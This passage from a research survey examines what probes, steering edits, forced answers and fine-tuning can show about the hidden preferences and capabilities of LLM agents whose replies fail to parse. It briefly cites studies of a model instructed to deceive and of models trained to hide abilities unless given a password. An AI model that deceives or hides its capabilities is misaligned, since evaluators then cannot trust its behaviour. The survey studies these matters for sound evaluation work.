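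The strictest control required telling direct causes apart from correlations and common causes, with 24 questions of each of six types. The probe was again perfect, but so were the model's yes-or-no answers. This result supports the probe but doesn't reproduce the gap between probe and answers that the paper set out to explain. Ding and Zhang are therefore wrong to write that the gap survives this control.

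Changing the answer format recovered most of the missing answers without using hidden states. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 26.3% of the questions when it had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether one thing caused another, but on 98.8% when it chose the direction of cause from two options, labelled A and B. The second format may be easier because it rules out the possibility that neither thing caused the other. Even so, the model could give the right answer in that format to most of the questions it got wrong with "yes" or "no".

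Ding and Zhang also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B used the signal. They measured how much its next-token probabilities changed when they swapped cause and effect in 30 ordinary questions. Removing a direction associated with the causal answer reduced this change by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The direction therefore seems to affect the model's predictions, at least when the evidence agrees with common sense.

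Pushing the hidden state along the same direction did not correct the answers to the questions that contradicted common sense, and accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the whole hidden state from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But the researchers copied it at layer 27 of 28, when the model had nearly finished computing its answer, so they may mostly have transferred the other question's answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model could have used its own information about the original question.

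### Information that a model doesn't appear to need

In a simpler task, researchers can check more precisely which information a model needs. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. After "([{", for example, the model must write "}" before "]", so it has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

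Probes could read how deeply each position was nested, but removing the directions they used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Preventing the model from attending to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need those directions at the point where Sharma and colleagues removed them, but it doesn't show that the model never uses information about depth. In further tests, they found that this information helped determine where the model directed its attention. The model may already have used this information by the time the probe read it.

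Conversely, Huang and Chang (2025) found in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* that some hidden states in an object-counting vision model strongly affected its answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

### What does a failed edit show?

When a probe can read out a signal but editing that signal doesn't change the action, the model may not use the signal, the edit may have been too crude, or the probe may have found a correlate of what drives the action. Of the experiments above, those on the bracket models come closest to showing an unused signal, while the triage probe could easily have relied on correlates, such as who wrote the case.

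In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that a probe can rely heavily on features that have little effect on the model's answer. They studied Gemma-2-9B as it judged statements true or false after being instructed to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into thousands of separate features, to identify the features most important to the probe and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

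Only 12 of the probe's top 100 features were also among the top 100 for the model's answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6% of the answers, while removing an equal number of shared features changed 13% to 27%. Every answer was still "True" or "False", so the edits had not simply broken the model's output. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers. The probe had therefore found something that affected the model's answers, but most of its top features were poor evidence of what that was.

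Other failed edits may have missed the right direction. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that perfectly distinguished questions about real places, people and things from questions about invented ones. Adding it didn't make the model refuse to answer questions about the invented ones, and made it fabricate more. Many directions could make the same distinction, and the ones the researchers compared were nearly perpendicular to one another, so a probe can easily learn one that has little control over the answer.

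Formatting was easier to control. In the same model, one direction could be used to detect whether a reply would wrap its JSON in code fences. Adding that direction removed the fences on all 32 arithmetic questions without making any answer wrong. Information that a probe can read does sometimes drive the action. The strongest evidence is the tool-call vector in Qwen3-8B, which could start or suppress calls. Cheng and colleagues also changed tool decisions by steering.

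Edits can also fail when a model has more than one copy of the same information. Suppose an agent calls the calculator if either of two features is active, and both become active when it reads a large number. If only one feature is removed, the agent still calls the calculator, although it uses both. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this redundancy as a reason removing a single feature often produces false negatives.

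Che and Li found a possible example in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested how a direction that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones affects whether the model declines to answer. Setting the direction to its value for unfamiliar names reproduced 89% of the natural difference, but removing that value eliminated only 7%. If they had tested only removal, they would have concluded that the direction hardly mattered.

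The effect of an edit also depends on which layers and tokens it changes. When Che and Li removed a refusal signal at one layer and one token, refusals fell by 6 percentage points. Removing the refusal direction at every layer and token reduced them by 45 points. Okcu and colleagues edited only a short window near the end of the reasoning, so their small effects are weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal elsewhere.

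But a strong edit may show that a feature can control a model without showing that it normally does. Che and Li also tested a feature that researchers had linked to unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B. Strong steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature near the top of its normal range, the share rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

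A failed edit is more informative if the same method can change something else it should affect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B. Their prompts described a gain or loss as either final or still open, which affects how much risk people take. A direction in the hidden states distinguished the two versions in 91% of new pairs, but steering along it had a median effect of zero on how much the model bet.

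As a check, steering the model with a similar direction raised the share of prompts it classified as having a final outcome only from 14.0% to 19.8%. The edit barely changed the model's judgment of what the direction was supposed to represent, so its failure to change the bets doesn't show that the model ignored this information when betting.

Steering can also make answers malformed. Walsh and Barkett asked for exactly two whole numbers, but at one steering strength, 222 of 648 replies didn't comply. Tiwari and colleagues therefore interpreted an edit's effect only if the model still gave a valid answer. This rule would exclude most runs of an agent whose replies are usually malformed even without steering. For such an agent, researchers could first check on well-formed runs that an edit changes both the forced answer and the action the model writes. They could then measure the edit's effect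 on forced answers.

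## What can be concluded when a model returns nothing usable?

When a parser finds no action in a model's reply, the only certain conclusion is that this parser couldn't read this reply. Researchers usually want to conclude more, either that the model had chosen an action anyway or that it was unable to choose one. The possible claims need different evidence, and they are listed here from the easiest to support to the hardest:

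| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The answer was malformed | The reply and the parser that rejected it |
| Relevant information was present | A probe that predicts something relevant, such as whether the task needs a tool, better than the same probe trained on shuffled labels |
| The model preferred one action | A readout of the model's own choice that gives one action a clear lead; a probe must also beat a text-only baseline |
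| The preference would have governed behaviour in another format | The same decisions in a format the model can write, where it writes the predicted actions |
| The model has the capability to choose well | Reliably good choices across many tasks in at least one format, with controls for memorised or lucky answers |

The claims are ordered by how much evidence they need, but a claim that needs more evidence doesn't always imply the ones that need less. For example, a model that usually chooses tools well may have had no preference in one particular run, perhaps because a length limit cut off its reasoning. A model can also have a stable preference without being able to choose tools well, as when it picks the wrong tool in every format.

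### How reports claim too much

The most common mistake is to describe information found in the hidden states as a choice or an ability, as in Sun and colleagues' claim that agents "already know" when to call tools. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) goes further. It tests models by asking them questions, comparing probabilities and probing hidden states, and it calls what the probes find "competence". Instruction tuning improved the models' answers but barely changed the probe results, which the paper takes to mean that performance improved while competence stayed the same. But the probe results would also stay the same if the probes read information that the models don't use to answer.

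Even a successful edit to the hidden states can mislead. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models to explain their answers and tested whether the explanations drew on the hint.

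In one model, a direction in the hidden states recovered the hint almost perfectly, and editing along it had a larger effect than editing along a comparable random direction. But when Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the same way to scrambled labels, editing along it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on what the hint was. Without this check, the first two results would normally be taken as evidence that the model used the hint. Someone who edits an agent's "calculate" direction should therefore run the same check with shuffled action labels.

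Reports also make the opposite mistake of treating a malformed answer as proof of inability. The model that scored 0 out of 200 because it left out the answer line would have looked incapable of tasks it mostly solved. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* calls this mistake "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that failing a test always shows a lack of the ability tested.

### How much a malformed answer should change our minds

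A malformed answer is evidence about whether the model had a definite preference, but usually weak evidence. We can work out how weak with Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | definite preference) / P(evidence | no definite preference)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent had a definite preference, and that its answers are malformed 40% of the time when it has one and 50% of the time when it doesn't. A malformed answer then multiplies the odds that it had a preference by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%.

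Now a probe for definite preferences fires. How much this adds depends mainly on how often the probe fires when there is no preference to find:

| Evidence so far | Rate with a preference | Rate without one | Odds | Probability of a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 50% |
| Malformed answer | 40% | 50% | 0.80 | 44% |
| Malformed answer, and a selective probe fires | 80% | 30% | 2.13 | 68% |
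| Malformed answer, and an unselective probe fires | 80% | 70% | 0.91 | 48% |

Both probes detect 80% of real preferences. The unselective one might be responding to the prompt instead of the model's choice, so we learn little about whether the model had a preference when it fires. Readers can't tell the two probes apart if a paper reports only the 80% figure.

If the selective probe stays silent, the probability falls to 19%, and if the unselective one does, to 35%.

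The probe's rates have to be measured on malformed runs, which are the hardest to label. Suppose a researcher measures the 30% false-positive rate on well-formed runs, but the probe fires in 60% of malformed runs without a preference, because long prompts both break the format and trigger the probe. When the probe fires on a malformed run, the probability that the model had a preference is then 52% instead of 68%.

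A malformed answer can also be evidence that the model had a definite preference. If the model mostly breaks the format when it tries to call a tool, its answers might be malformed 50% of the time when it has a definite preference and 40% of the time when it doesn't. A malformed answer would then raise the probability of a definite preference from 50% to 56%. Identifying which action the model preferred would still take a separate readout.

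### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (what shows on a given occasion) gives researchers a reason to look past a failed answer. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes three things that can make a competent model fail:

- The test demands something extra, such as a judgment about grammar in place of a grammatical sentence.
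- The model gets too little computation, for example because it has to answer without reasoning first.
- Another process inside the model interferes. Small models that had already learned a general method for modular addition still gave wrong answers while memorised ones got in the way.

Each has a counterpart in malformed answers: a strict JSON requirement, a short length limit, or a habit of opening with prose.

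The best evidence that such demands affect weaker models more comes from *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, which tested 13 open base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, the models either wrote an answer freely or had their probabilities for a fixed set of answers compared. The tasks were number puzzles and trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. (The answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first.)

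The gap between the two methods tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for the number puzzles but not for the trick questions, and it was barely present in the Pythia models. During training, one 7-billion-parameter model could pick the right answer to the puzzles before it could write it.

Some of this gap may not reflect hidden ability, because a model can pick the correct answer just by preferring it to the listed alternatives. On the trick questions, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but strongly preferred other, odd answers to both. Comparing only the correct and intuitive answers would make such a model look able to solve these questions, even though it would almost never give the right answer.

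Some linguists reject the distinction between competence and performance for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* quotes Roni Katzir's view that when models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives a reason. People struggle with sentences that have clauses nested in the middle, and the usual explanation is limited working memory, not ignorance of grammar. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences.

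More computation does help with some failures, though. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation many times before answering. When asked what was too big to fit in some mason jars, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. The paper also cites an experiment on nested sentences in which models did at least as well as people once the prompt included a few examples. So the distinction is useful for language models, but each claim that relies on it needs its own evidence.

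Without that evidence, we can't test a claim of hidden competence, because someone can blame every malformed answer on the format. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that failure shows a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. This rule is sensible if "equally good" means more than conceivable. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* offers a more practical test, which counts a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question.

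Researchers can check the first condition by removing the format requirement and seeing whether the model does better. Whether the second holds depends on which ability they mean. Writing JSON is part of operating a program that accepts only JSON, but it is not part of recognising that a date question calls for calculation.

Researchers also disagree about whether failures or successes are more informative. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) gives much more weight to positive results on well-designed tests than to negative ones, but accepts that repeated failures, for example with negation, point to real weaknesses. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that a failure proves a particular model in a particular setting is not a good model of human cognition, while a success only suggests where to look next.

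For agents, these positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A thousand malformed replies are strong evidence that the agent doesn't work with its current prompt and parser, but weak evidence about how the same model would do with a different prompt.

### What does it take to have a capability?

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) offers a philosophical definition that fits this situation well. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The conditions include the prompt and how the software samples tokens. A model "tries" when its output is best explained as directed at the task, whether or not the model has intentions.

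One proposed behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task checks that its output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model prompted to always output 57 also gives the right answer, but it fails the test because its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24.

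If a reader can tell which action a malformed answer names, researchers can test whether the model chose that action by changing the question. Suppose the model responds to a date question with a paragraph proposing a calculation. It should still propose one when someone rewords the question, but not when someone asks for the capital of France. If it proposes a calculation for both the date and the capital, it is doing so out of habit and isn't choosing between actions.

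On this definition, success in one format is enough for a general capability. An agent that picks good actions when it replies with a single letter can choose actions well, even if its JSON never parses. Harding and Sharadin also recognise a narrower kind of capability, tied to the conditions in which people will use the model. If a developer won't change the JSON requirement, this agent lacks the narrower capability, which is the one that matters to that developer.

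Malformed answers expose a weakness in the definition. Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure throws out replies in which the model didn't try and measures success on the rest. If an agent produces 1,000 replies, and only 30 count as attempts but all 30 are right, it gets a perfect score based on 3% of its replies. Read literally, the definition would grant every capability to a model that never tries, because such a model never fails. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks, and suggest looking at its internal states in such cases. At the least, an evaluation should report how many replies it threw out.

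### Can a model know an answer that it never gives?

The strictest test of hidden knowledge so far is *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025). They pair each correct answer to a question with each wrong one, and measure knowledge of the fact by how often a score ranks the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states ranks answers better than every score based on its token probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

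The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it collected each model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples, and used a language model to grade them. If the reference answer was missing, it was added to the candidates.

The internal score came from a linear probe that predicted whether an answer was correct. The three external scores were the probability of the answer's text, the same probability corrected for length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

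One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The text probability ranked three pairs correctly, the "True" score five and the probe all eight.

The probe beat the best external score for every model and type of question, by a relative average of 40% (for example, ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%). The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, whose "True" score was much better than its other external scores. The size of the gap therefore depends on which external scores researchers try. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 questions, while the external scores used the model's probabilities unchanged.

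The most surprising cases are correct answers that the models never gave. On 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On about one in eight of these (7.2% of all questions), the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong answer.

A random score would match this rate if there were typically seven wrong candidates, so luck could explain some cases with few wrong candidates, such as the Volvo one. But questions about authors and spouses probably produced many more than seven, and luck can't explain the probe's consistent lead.

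The practical benefit was small. Choosing the sample the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the reference answer, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

This is good evidence that a model can contain more factual information than its answers show, but it doesn't carry over to preferences among actions. Whether Volvo makes the B58 is a fact about the world, so Gekhman and colleagues can check the probe against an answer key even if the model never writes "Volvo Buses". There is no answer key for what a model prefers. If an agent never names "calculate" in 1,000 attempts and gives it almost no probability, a probe that returns "calculate" may have detected that calculating would be best, rather than a preference for it. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, hidden states predicted optimal moves far better than the moves the agent made. To call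 the probe's result a hidden preference, we need evidence from the model's behaviour, for example that it picks "calculate" when the format is easier.

### Does training on the format reveal a choice or teach one?

Another way to test for a preference behind malformed answers is to teach the model the format with a small amount of fine-tuning, then see which actions it writes. The training examples must not teach the model when to choose each action, so the prompts can name the action, as in "write the object for search", with equal numbers of each. Before training, the researcher can record forced answers on a separate set of decisions, then compare them with the actions that the model writes in JSON after training. A close match would suggest that the format was the main obstacle. The model's single-letter answers should also stay the same, because a change would mean that training had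 shifted its preferences.

If the training examples do contain good choices, it becomes much harder to know whether training revealed an ability or created one. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, an ability that a model can't yet show and one that it lacks can look identical before training. They propose to measure how much the model has to learn:

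excess description length = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, measured here in bits. Suppose the loss is 5 bits on the first example, 2 on the second and 0.5 on every later one, including new examples. Counting only the loss above 0.5, the model has absorbed 4.5 + 1.5 = 6 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily from 5 to 0.5 over 1,000 examples, the model has absorbed about 2,250 bits. The first pattern is more typical of revealing an ability, and the second of teaching one.

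Random labels give a total near zero because they contain nothing that helps with new examples. Learning a format causes a brief early drop in the loss, separate from learning the task. For an agent, a researcher could add up the loss on the action's name separately from the loss on the brackets and quotation marks.

Experiments suggest that very little training can sometimes elicit a model's latent capabilities. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits, often from a single example, can unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the targeted performance gap.

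Fast learning still doesn't prove that the ability was already there, because some rules are easy to teach. If "calculate" is right in nearly every training example, a model can learn to always write "calculate" from very few bits. The test set should therefore include many tasks where another action is best. It would also help to train a copy of the model on an arbitrary rule of similar complexity, such as choosing an action by the question's first letter. If the copy learns that rule just as quickly, then fast learning isn't evidence that the model already had the ability.

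In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show certain abilities only when given a password, so they knew the abilities were present when they compared methods for revealing them without it. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, prefilling and adding examples to the prompt worked moderately well, and steering was ineffective. A model trained to hide an ability may differ from one that can't write JSON, but the result is another reason not to infer much from failed steering.

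Comparing a model before and after training also requires identical test conditions. An earlier version of Strozzi's study concluded that the smallest model had learned only the format. But the score from before training was measured with different software, which made it too low. With the same software and tolerant grading, training improved the effect of the written procedure by 7 points, from −7.5 to −0.5. Format learning alone wouldn't explain that, so Strozzi withdrew the earlier conclusion.

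### What to report

A report that a model returned nothing usable should give readers enough to judge which of these claims it supports. Here is what that might look like for the date agent, with invented numbers for 1,000 runs on similar questions:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Parse rate, with causes | 40 replies parsed, of which 30 chose "calculate"; 610 were finished prose and 350 hit the length limit |
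| Tolerant grading | A grader found a clear choice in 500 of the 960 malformed replies: 430 "calculate" and 70 "search" |
| Candidate scores, with the total probability on valid actions | The three actions had a total probability of 0.02 at the start of the reply and 0.97 after a prefill, when "calculate" had 70% of that total |
| Baselines | A probe for the agent's single-letter choices had an AUROC of 0.84 on new questions, against 0.83 for a text-only classifier |
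| Strongest claim supported | A stated choice in 540 runs, usually "calculate"; in the other 460, only that the answer was malformed |

The last row differs between runs because the evidence differs. In 540 replies, the parser or the grader found an action in the agent's own words. For the other 460, the forced answer favours "calculate" only after a prefill that changed the context, and the probe does no better than a classifier that takes the question as input.

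Across all 1,000 runs, the share that favoured "calculate" could be anywhere from 46% to 92%, so the report shouldn't say that the agent preferred it in most of them. It also shouldn't say that the agent can't choose an action, since the agent clearly named one in more than half of the runs. If the 350 replies that hit the length limit make up most of the unreadable ones, the easiest next experiment is to raise the limit.
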